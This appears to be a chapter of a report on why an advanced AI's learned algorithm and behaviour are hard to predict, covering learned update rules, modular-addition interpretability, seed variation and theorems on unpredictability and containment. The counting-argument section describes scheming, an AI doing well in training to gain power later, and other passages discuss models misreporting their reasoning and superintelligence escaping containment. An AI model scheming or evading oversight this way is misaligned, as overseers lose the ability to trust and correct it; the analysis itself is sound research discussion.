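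Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, calls the workings of the learning rule Disco103 an "uninspected black box" and studies them by interfering with them. The rule has a memory that carries over from one update to the next. In Catch, a simple game with a falling ball, agents learned well when Luo multiplied all the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after every update, they learned well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The designers gave the rule a memory, but the search determined how the rule would use it, and it took an experiment on the finished rule to discover that use.

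Luo also swapped the effects of the controls partway through the game. Disco103 seemed to recover better than DQN, leading by 0.516 on Luo's measure. But the DQN agent kept training on stored experience from before the swap, and its storage capacity differed from Disco103's. With equal capacities, DQN led by 0.090. Luo concludes that the original difference could come from the stored data instead of the rule. It is therefore easy to misjudge a machine-found rule even when the rule is available to test.

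### When AI systems do the research

People still chose what DiscoRL would search over and how to score the results, but AI systems can now do more of the work. Genewein and colleagues point to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and automatic tests select the better versions. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that takes up much of the computing in AI. *DiscoGen (2026)* introduces a way to generate tasks for AI systems that try to discover machine-learning algorithms. It presents two of the discovered algorithms as evidence that the best attempts do more than rework existing methods.

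The laboratories reported the newest figures in Genewein and colleagues' account. OpenAI says its systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, and have found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. These figures show how much technical work AI systems can attempt, but they don't measure how much AI research the systems do. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun", although current systems already speed up some of it, for instance by writing code.

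Automation makes the design harder to forecast partly because it could increase the number of ideas tried. Suppose each unusual idea has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a better design than those on the forecaster's list. If researchers test 100 such ideas a year, there is about a 1% chance that at least one succeeds. If AI systems test 10,000 a year, the chance is about 63%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the ideas are independent, but it illustrates why the probability given to "something else" could be too low if it is based on the past pace of human research.

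The calculation depends on how many ideas the systems can test, which may be far fewer than they can propose. Genewein and colleagues note that even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for larger and larger experiments to finish. They also think self-improvement could stall if nobody can judge the results well enough.

AI systems can also improve their successors without changing the design. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, became superhuman by learning from games against itself, while its architecture and training method stayed fixed. If most automated research produces better training data in this way, the design may stay familiar even as abilities grow quickly.

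The uncertainty is greater when AI systems change the training procedure itself. Developers can normally read the rule that will adjust a model's weights, but a rule like Disco103 is itself a trained network. If an AGI learned by such a rule, its developers could have the rule's code and parameters and still be unable to explain how it turned experience into changes in the AGI's weights.

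## Why knowing the design does not reveal the learned algorithm

A developer can know a model's design completely and still not know what the finished model will compute, because several algorithms may reach equally low loss on the training data but behave differently on other data. Researchers call this underdetermination. The clinic's two sorting programs were a small example of it.

### Adding on a clock face

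The best-studied case is modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a clock. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12.

There are 25 pairs of numbers to add modulo 5. Suppose we train a network on 15 of them. Each of the other ten answers could be any number from 0 to 4, so 5^10 (9,765,625) functions fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them is addition. A network that memorised the 15 answers and output 0 for everything else could have as low a training loss as one that had learned to add.

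*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small transformer that went from one such solution to another. It was trained to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised the training examples, answering all of them correctly but doing badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. It happened only when training included regularisation, here a penalty on large weights.

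Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network added. It places each number on a circle and represents it by the sine and cosine of its angle. On a 12-hour clock, measuring clockwise from the top, 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The network combines the sines and cosines using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

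For 10 and 5, the first comes to (0.5 × −0.866) − (−0.866 × 0.5) = 0, and the second to (−0.866 × −0.866) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is the position of 3. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. Here 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, only slightly less than the right answer's 1. The network avoids this problem by adding up the scores from five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. If the five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

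Sums of cosines at these five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance, but it improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. This is strong evidence that the network used the trigonometric method, which few people would have guessed from the design and the task.

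### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this method the clock algorithm and reported a different one, the pizza algorithm, in very similar networks. The pizza algorithm also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two being added. The midpoint of 10 and 5 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 7.5 on the clock face. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1.5. Every pair that adds up to 3 on the clock has its midpoint on the line through 1.5 and 7.5, and every other sum has its own line. The network finds the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint, much as one could tell which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

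This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, 9 and 3 add up to 0, and 10 and 4 add up to 2, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint alone can't distinguish the sums. Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs were still harder. Their network used several circles, which compensated for this because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another.

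Both networks answered every question correctly, so Zhong and colleagues needed other ways to tell them apart. They calculated how a small change in the internal representation of each number would affect the output. The two effects should match in the pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint of the two representations, but they generally differ in the clock algorithm, which multiplies the numbers' coordinates together. The similarity between the effects was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

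The pizza algorithm should also give the right answer a higher score when the two numbers are close together on the circle, because their midpoint is then further from the centre. Zhong and colleagues measured how much this score varied for reasons other than the distance between the numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. They then cut the pizza network down to one circle at a time and compared its output with each formula. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output, and the clock formula about 75%.

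The two networks differed in one design feature, attention, which determines how much information a transformer takes from each token. The clock network had ordinary attention, while the pizza network gave every token the same fixed weight. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two, they found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock, which came at a higher strength in wider networks. The design therefore gave some information about the algorithm, but researchers learned this only by training many networks and studying their internals. Many networks also fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

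### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem concerns recovering a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

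In their account, each group of neurons supplies a rough clue of this kind by responding to a set of numbers that includes the right answer. Combining several of these sets identifies the answer. Their theory also predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they confirmed this across several architectures and a wide range of moduli.

In a follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, go further and conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. They examined a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, and found that the clock network also combined the numbers by adding their positions, as the pizza algorithm does. They then trained hundreds more networks and found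 that those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable from those with fixed attention. However, this evidence doesn't include confirmation by an independent team, and their method covers only modular addition.

As with the two versions of Euclid's method, this dispute is partly about how much detail should count. Both intact networks get all 3,481 sums right, so the difference doesn't affect their behaviour. But when Zhong and colleagues cut each network down to a single circle, the pizza network failed completely at certain distances between the two numbers, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

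### Equal scores, different behaviour

Researchers can test a modular-addition network on every possible input, but they can't do this for a language model. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) showed how much an ordinary test can miss. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

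On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a harder test with sentences such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On questions of this type, the copies' scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would have given 50%.

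A likely reason is that the training data allowed a shortcut. In ordinary data, if the second sentence contains only words from the first, the first usually implies the second. A copy that used this shortcut and a copy that attended to grammar could therefore get similar scores on the standard test. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that relied on word overlap and the copies that generalised better lay in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights. This suggests that they had learned different solutions, rather than the same solution to different degrees. But the copies were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in the harder test, so the training data constrained some kinds of behaviour much more than others.

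BERT is tiny by today's standards, but the same pattern has appeared in newer experiments with other models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained a small transformer from scratch 278 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The data consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified cities only by codes and never gave their coordinates, so each model had to construct its own map. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the test mixed cities from the two groups.

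The models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but their best accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Their median accuracy on new questions of the kind they had trained on was 89%. The loss also poorly predicted which models would generalise, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that did best on the mixed test.

Yang and Park tested whether the internal map caused the difference. Giving a model the cities' true coordinates raised its accuracy on the mixed test from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates gave no improvement. They also trained two poor models to imitate the outputs of one of the best. The poor models' top choice of next token already matched the good model's 81% of the time, and imitation raised this to 83–84%, but their accuracy on the mixed test stayed at about 7%. When Yang and Park made them copy the good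 model's internal representation, their accuracy rose to 27% and 28%. How the models produced their outputs therefore greatly affected what they could learn next, but this was hard to tell from the outputs alone.

The random choices made during fine-tuning mattered much less in this experiment, except for models near the borderline between poor and good performance. McCoy's copies of BERT varied widely despite sharing their pretraining, so BERT may have been a borderline case for this kind of grammar.

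Yang and Park also found that copying a representation could transfer an ability between versions of two real language models, with 160 million and 410 million weights. Today's leading models are far larger, and repeating the full experiment on one would mean paying for its pretraining hundreds of times, so most of the direct evidence comes from small models.

Models with the same average score may still give different individual answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two fine-tuned copies of a language model that are each 60% accurate, although only 20% of their predictions overlap.

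### Evidence that networks converge

If networks trained on similar data nearly always learned similar algorithms, people could study one network and predict much about the next. There is some evidence that they do learn similar algorithms. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 pretraining runs of language models, ten at each of five sizes, and reports highly consistent training dynamics, with a few outliers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a model that takes images of numbers and generates an image of their modular sum. This model also uses trigonometric identities, despite being a very different kind of network.

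Separately trained models may converge more when they are larger. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that such models gave to the next token. The models first became more alike, then diverged, and then slowly converged again. The last phase was faster in larger models and never happened in the smallest. Convergence was also stronger for common words than for rare ones, so the result is less reassuring about behaviour in rare situations.

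In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that as vision models and language models improve, they tend to become more alike in which things they represent as similar. They suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical representation of reality. On their measure, the match between vision and language models reached only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. They left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or reflected major differences.

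Systems that agree in this way can still behave differently. Two systems could have very similar maps of a city and use them to go to different places. The BERT copies also agreed on most ordinary questions, and their differences showed only on sentences of a particular type.

Training also seems to favour simple solutions, which is another reason to expect convergence. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis studied small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 followed by 38 zeros. When the researchers picked weights at random, the networks computed simple functions far more often than complicated ones. If many more settings of the weights produce a simple function, training is more likely to find one.

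Regularisation can add to this bias. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that only two families of solutions matter much in modular addition, those that memorise and those that generalise. Generalising solutions can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so a penalty on large weights gradually shifts the network towards them.

A preference for simplicity makes some solutions much more likely than others, but the simplest solution that fits the training data may not be the one the developers want. Checking whether the words overlap is simpler than using English grammar, and on the harder test some BERT copies behaved as if they had learned only to check for overlap.

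### Does counting the possible algorithms help?

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses an argument that uses the number of possible solutions to predict what training will produce. It concerns scheming, in which an AI performs well in training as a way of gaining power later. In outline:

1. A model that does well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since many such goals would give it a reason to do well in training.
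3. So more of the possible models that do well are schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith put more weight on a looser version, in which the variety of goals that could lead to scheming is a reason to take the possibility seriously unless something specific rules it out. He estimated the chance of scheming at roughly 25% if developers used standard methods to train goal-directed AIs capable of it.

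Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. In Nanda's network, for example, training left out about 8,900 pairs, each of which could have had any of 113 answers. The number of functions that fit the training data therefore has more than 18,000 digits, and only one of those functions is addition. The network still learned to add, which would practically never happen if all those functions were equally likely.

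This is a good objection to treating every function as equally likely, but it doesn't show that the training data alone determine which algorithm a network learns. Without the penalty on large weights, Nanda's network kept memorising, as counting every function equally would have predicted. A defender of Carlsmith's argument can also count differently, treating an algorithm as more likely if it is simple or if more settings of the network's weights produce it. Schemers might still be more likely than non-schemers on such a count, because a long-term goal can be simple to specify. But the argument then depends on how likely training is to produce each algorithm, and there is no agreed way to calculate this for the goals of an advanced AI.

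For small models, researchers can estimate how likely training is to produce each algorithm by repeating the training. In Yang and Park's experiment, 15 of 278 runs (5.4%) generalised well. Nobody could have obtained that figure by counting the possible maps of the world. Knowing that many algorithms are possible is a reason for uncertainty, but without repeated runs or a good theory of training, researchers can't calculate a probability from it.

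### Recovering the algorithm after training

Interpretability is the study of how a trained model produces its outputs. Its explanations of how networks do modular arithmetic are among its most complete, yet researchers have had to revise them repeatedly. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed one step of the pizza algorithm for modular addition by running every possible input through the part of the network that performs it, without explaining how that part worked. Checking every input is easy when there are a few thousand, but infeasible for all possible English text.

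The algorithm researchers find can also depend on their mathematical tools. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a mixture of nearly all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this appearance came from a method of analysis suited to addition. Using a method suited to multiplication, it finds that the networks turn multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms.

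In multiplication modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting with 3^0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so 2 is 3^2 and 6 is 3^3. These can be multiplied by adding their exponents, which gives 3^5, or 5. That matches the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The networks had been using an orderly method, but earlier researchers hadn't found the right way to look for it.

Large language models are much harder to study. In 2025, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the usual school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to find its own way of doing it. A model can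 therefore give a wrong account of its reasoning even when its answer is right, so developers can't rely on asking it which algorithm it learned.

Anthropic's researchers said that their method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work. More generally, Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that several explanations often fit the same behaviour, that researchers propose many of them only after seeing the results, and that some networks may have no short description that a person could understand. Behaviour alone can put some bounds on a system's world model, but it doesn't identify the whole algorithm.

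Better tools may overcome some of these limits, but interpretability still needs a trained model to examine. Findings from one model can help with the next if their design and training are similar enough. For example, McCracken's formula for the number of circles should apply to a modular-addition network that nobody has trained yet. But the first AGI may differ from earlier systems in the respects that matter, and researchers would then have to check whether the old findings still held.

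Developers can examine a model during training, which could give them some warning before they release it. Nanda and colleagues found measures that showed the trigonometric method forming gradually, well before accuracy on new pairs jumped. But to calculate those measures, they needed to know which five frequencies to track, which they had learned from the finished network.

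## Proofs that a smarter system cannot be predicted, and what they show

Even if researchers recovered a model's whole learned algorithm, they might still be unable to predict what the model would do. Several writers have tried to prove that this is unavoidable when a system is smarter than the people studying it. Some of their arguments start from what intelligence is, and others from theorems about computer programs in general.

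### From predicting to matching

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives the shortest proof. It concerns superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So that person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition nobody is, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

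He repeated the proof a year later in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). The proof is about predicting the system's actions, and he means it to hold even when people know its final goal.

The reasoning works well for chess. Someone who could work out in her head, within the time allowed, the move a strong program would make in any position could play as well as the program by making those moves. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, could not work out its moves this way.

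The inference from predicting a system to matching its intelligence is weaker when the predictor is slow. A clerk with a copy of the weights, the inputs and unlimited paper could eventually work out the same words as the system, perhaps without understanding any of them, and nobody would call the clerk as smart as the system. If a word takes a trillion steps of arithmetic and the clerk does one step a second, each word takes the clerk about 32,000 years. The answer would come too late to be a forecast unless the operators paused the system while they waited. The proof therefore needs the extra condition that the prediction arrives in time.

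An operator could meet that condition by running a copy of the system on the same inputs, including any random numbers, and observing what it does before the original does it. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy is doing the predicting, but then the proof only limits what people can predict unaided, and a developer with a second computer can get round it. The practical obstacles are more serious. During a month's work, the system's inputs would include replies from other people. Someone must simulate those people for the copy or let the copy deal with them directly. If it deals with them directly, its actions have real effects before anyone can read the forecast.

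A person may also predict only some of a smarter system's decisions. When a chess program is in check and has one legal move, a beginner can predict it. In other positions, she might guess right a third of the time even though she plays far worse than the program. Skill can even make a system easier to predict. A good calculator will answer 391 when asked for 17 × 23, while a struggling pupil might give any of a dozen wrong answers.

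Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a system will surprise the predictor more as the gap in intelligence between them grows. He concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, but this doesn't follow from his proof. A chess program's moves can be surprising and still always be legal, so he would also have to show that no one can predict whether a smarter system's actions will be harmful.

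*Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008) gives a different proof, based on how many situations an observer can tell apart. Suppose the observer can distinguish three states of a robot and four states of its room, which makes 12 combinations. If the robot lasts for more than 12 steps, some combination must occur twice. If each combination always led to the same next one, the robot would then loop forever, which is impossible if its life is finite. So the same combination must at some point have led to different results. The paper proves that this happens whenever an entity's intelligence, on the paper's own measure, exceeds the number of combinations, provided the surroundings look deterministic to the observer. This kind of unpredictability therefore depends partly on the observer's instruments, since better ones can distinguish more combinations.

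### The prediction paradox

In an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect a trade-off between intelligence and predictability. They argue that intelligence is closely tied to the ability to predict, and that a smarter system predicts more efficiently. If a much simpler system could easily predict the smarter system's actions, the smarter system was less intelligent than it seemed. They call this a paradox because safety seems to require people to predict the systems that are hardest to predict.

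They do not require a forecast of every action. They ask only whether the results will fall within a chosen set, such as the futures in which humanity survives, and they argue that even this is impossible to know for certain:

1. No intelligent system can know for certain how its deliberation will end before it deliberates.
2. If people had an algorithm that predicted whether a sufficiently intelligent system would act safely, the system could run the algorithm on itself.
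3. It would then know in advance how its deliberation about unsafe actions would end.
4. So there can be no such algorithm.

They admit that the premise about deliberation is an appeal to intuition. A person choosing between pasta and ratatouille finds out what she will have by weighing the reasons. An observer who knew enough about her brain could in principle predict the choice, but the calculation would take far more work than choosing. To support the claim that the system could run the algorithm on itself, they assume that the algorithm must be simpler than the system and that an intelligent system can use anything sufficiently simpler than itself.

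A system that can read forecasts about itself can make them false. For example, if a machine with two buttons always presses the one the forecast doesn't name, any forecast it reads will be wrong, although forecasts it doesn't see can be right every time. Developers might therefore keep the forecasting algorithm, or the system's own code, away from the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone knows how to make a flexible learner incapable of something as specific as obtaining either one. They also consider using a predictor more complex than the system, but worry that it would be intelligent too and would need a predictor of its own.

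A more damaging reply is that a system can know something about all its possible decisions without knowing which one it will make. If a chess program could analyse its own code, it might establish that its next move will be legal before it has chosen the move. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that their argument concerns only deliberation that might lead to unsafe actions. But a safety check is supposed to find out whether a system's deliberation can lead to such actions, so the argument can't take that for granted.

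They concede that their argument does not apply to probabilistic forecasts. People can often be fairly sure of their own future decisions, such as not having ice cream for dinner. They argue against such forecasts by citing the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result from cybernetics, which they take to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. That seems too strong, since a filter that blocks a chess program's illegal moves must represent the rules of chess but not how the program chooses its moves. Their better objection is that, when the stakes are this high, a probability is of limited use without a reliable margin of error, and they know of no method that supplies one for systems likely to be generally intelligent.

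### Programs that may never stop

The other proofs build on a discovery from the 1930s about the limits of computation. A program may stop and give an answer, or it may run forever. For example, suppose a program keeps subtracting 2 from a whole number until it reaches exactly 0. If it starts from 6, it reaches 0 and stops, but if it starts from 7, it skips from 1 to −1 and never stops. The halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input.

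Running a program cannot always settle whether it will stop, because one that is still going after a year may stop tomorrow or never. Deciding whether a program stops can be as hard as solving a famous problem in mathematics. Anyone with a little training can write a program that searches for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is greater than 2, and stops if it finds them. For over 350 years nobody knew whether such numbers existed. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, published in 1995, established that they don't, so the program runs forever.

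Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proved that no method works for every program. A modern version of the proof starts by supposing that such a method exists, as a program named Halt. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, that takes the code of any program P and uses Halt to find out whether P would stop when given its own code as input. Contrary then enters an endless loop if Halt's answer is yes, and stops if it is no.

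When Contrary is run on its own code, it runs forever if Halt's answer is that it will stop, and stops if Halt's answer is that it will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so it can't be a method that always works. Contrary resembles the machine with two buttons, but sealing the prediction in an envelope doesn't help here, because Contrary contains its own copy of Halt and can compute the prediction itself.

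### Why there is no general test for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turned this into a result about dangerous programs. Suppose that a test named Harm could determine correctly, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Choose any computation, and build a program that does two things:

1. It runs the computation in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone.
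2. If the computation stops, it does something harmful.

This program, called HaltHarm, is harmful if and only if the computation stops, so applying Harm to it would reveal whether the computation stops. Since the same construction works for every computation, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such test exists.

For example, suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and opens the floodgates above a town once the search ends. The program is harmless, because the search never ends. But before Wiles proved the theorem, nobody could have proved the program harmless without in effect proving the theorem too. A perfect test for harm would have to settle this question and every other question that can be expressed as whether a particular program stops.

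Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control strategy that blocks a program when it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. Since this requires a test for harm, no single algorithm can do it in every case. They apply the result to superintelligence by assuming that the system can carry out any computation a computer can and has at least one harmful action available. Iyad Rahwan, one of the team, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that, as a result, people might not know whether the containment program was still analysing a threat or had already stopped the harmful AI.

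Operators could deal with that by setting a time limit and refusing to run any program that hadn't passed by then. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to tests that must also approve every harmless program. For example, a checker could reject every program that contains an instruction to open the floodgates. It would never approve a program that opens them by that instruction, but it would also reject the harmless Fermat program.

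Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, there will always be some small rate of error in judging whether a machine is harmful. Their theorem allows all of those errors to be false alarms. But a checker that rejected everything would also make only false alarms, so it matters how many useful systems a cautious checker could approve, which the theorem doesn't establish.

### Rice's theorem

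In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved a more general result about properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. For example, no general method can check whether a password program accepts exactly one password. The proof can use the same trick as HaltHarm, with a program that runs an arbitrary computation and, if that computation stops, then behaves like a program that has the property.

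Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived, because displaying superintelligence is a property that some programs have and others lack. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects that Rice's theorem does not cover properties that depend on how a program computes. Two programs can give identical answers at very different speeds, and he thinks speed is part of intelligence. If ChatGPT had taken a year over each reply, people would probably have thought it less intelligent.

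Fox makes a similar point about containment. A program might write a secret in its memory, erase it, and then give a harmless answer. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret, even though the output never contained it. He concludes that Rice's theorem leaves open whether there is a general test for containment that covers memory as well as output.

Fox is right that the theorem doesn't settle the matter, but he acknowledges that a property outside its scope may still have no general test. The trick behind HaltHarm seems to work for his own example. A program could run an arbitrary computation without revealing anything, then reveal the secret in its memory only if the computation stopped. A general test for leaks would therefore also solve the halting problem. This makes Fox's objection stronger for intelligence than for containment.

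### Particular programs

None of these theorems implies that any particular program is unpredictable. For example, a program that only prints one word will certainly stop. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is also no general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, yet companies make reliable calculators. They don't need to judge arbitrary programs, because they can write one that they know how to check.

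*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, argues that the result does not rule out practical safety work. As Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the reply, developers can avoid the theorem by building systems whose harmful behaviour doesn't depend on running arbitrary computations.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, as they do in train scheduling, but only if the program is of a highly restricted kind. A superintelligence that helped with epidemics or poverty would take in information about the whole world and run on a general-purpose programming language. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that language models with external memory can already carry out any computation, so they think it is up to developers to show that they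 can build highly intelligent systems without this generality.

But a system can run any computation without being able to do harm when the computation finishes. A web browser runs whatever code a page contains, and its developers can't tell in general whether that code will finish. They can still block the code from reading the user's files, although attackers sometimes find a way around this restriction. The theorem does not settle whether developers could build an AGI with barriers they can verify, which is an engineering question.

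The comparison with calculators is also less reassuring for trained models. An engineer writing a calculator's program can choose one that is easy to check, but training produces an algorithm that nobody chose for being easy to check.

Some very small programs are extremely hard to predict. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on the tape among those that have the same number of internal states and eventually stop. Ten rules fully describe a machine with two symbols and five states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper, the five-state record holder left 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 other machines would ever stop. An online collaboration settled the remaining cases in 2024 and confirmed the record.

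A system's size is a poor guide to how hard its behaviour is to judge. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be harder to judge than a busy beaver because it would have far more states. But an engineer may find a million lines of orderly code easier to check than ten rules found by a search for extreme behaviour. Training a model is also a search, but it selects for low loss rather than for being hard to predict.

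### Finite machines

The halting problem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same loop forever, so running it for 2ⁿ steps is enough to find out whether it stops. That takes at most 1,024 steps with 10 bits, but with 300 bits it could take about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An ordinary phone has billions of bits. Fox gives the general rule that a limit on a program's memory implies a limit on its running time, which grows exponentially with the memory.

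A limit on time is more useful. To find out whether a program with a known input will try to open the floodgates in its first million steps, someone can run it for a million steps with the controls disconnected. Testing every possible input this way is usually impractical. If the program receives just 100 yes-or-no answers from outside, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of answers. A general test for real machines is therefore possible in principle but would often take too much computation, unless the system's structure lets people rule out many cases at once.

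### Computations without shortcuts

There is often a quicker way to get the result of a computation than running it. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 takes 999 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 500,500 almost immediately. A computation is irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so finding the result of step n takes roughly as much work as going through all the steps before it. Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the idea, conjectured that most computations are irreducible.

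His best-known example, Rule 30, repeatedly updates a row of 0s and 1s. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, the cell takes the value of its left-hand neighbour in the next row. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of that value. If the first row is a single 1 surrounded by 0s, the next three rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle cell's values begin 1, 1, 0, 1 and continue with no obvious pattern. If Rule 30 is irreducible, nobody can find the middle cell of the millionth row without doing about as much work as computing the rows before it.

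Yampolskiy cites irreducibility alongside Rice's theorem as an established limit on prediction, but irreducibility is less well established. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) describes Wolfram's claim as a conjecture and aims to supply the robust definition it lacked. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still calls certain computations "candidates" for irreducibility.

Irreducibility would not prevent someone from predicting a system by running a copy on a faster computer. It also need not rule out rougher predictions. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who studied patterns like Rule 30 and found that even irreducible ones can be predictable on a large scale. They built simpler rules that reproduce the large-scale behaviour without tracking the details. Similarly, people might correctly predict that an AGI will finish a legal brief by Friday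 without being able to predict any of its sentences.

Genewein and colleagues raise a related problem about what a superintelligence will be able to do, rather than what it will choose to do. Theory gives some firm limits. For example, playing provably perfect chess would require searching more positions than any computer could manage. But this barely limits how strong a program can be in practice, because approximate methods already play superbly with a tiny fraction of the computation. A useful limit would also have to rule out good approximate solutions, and few results do.

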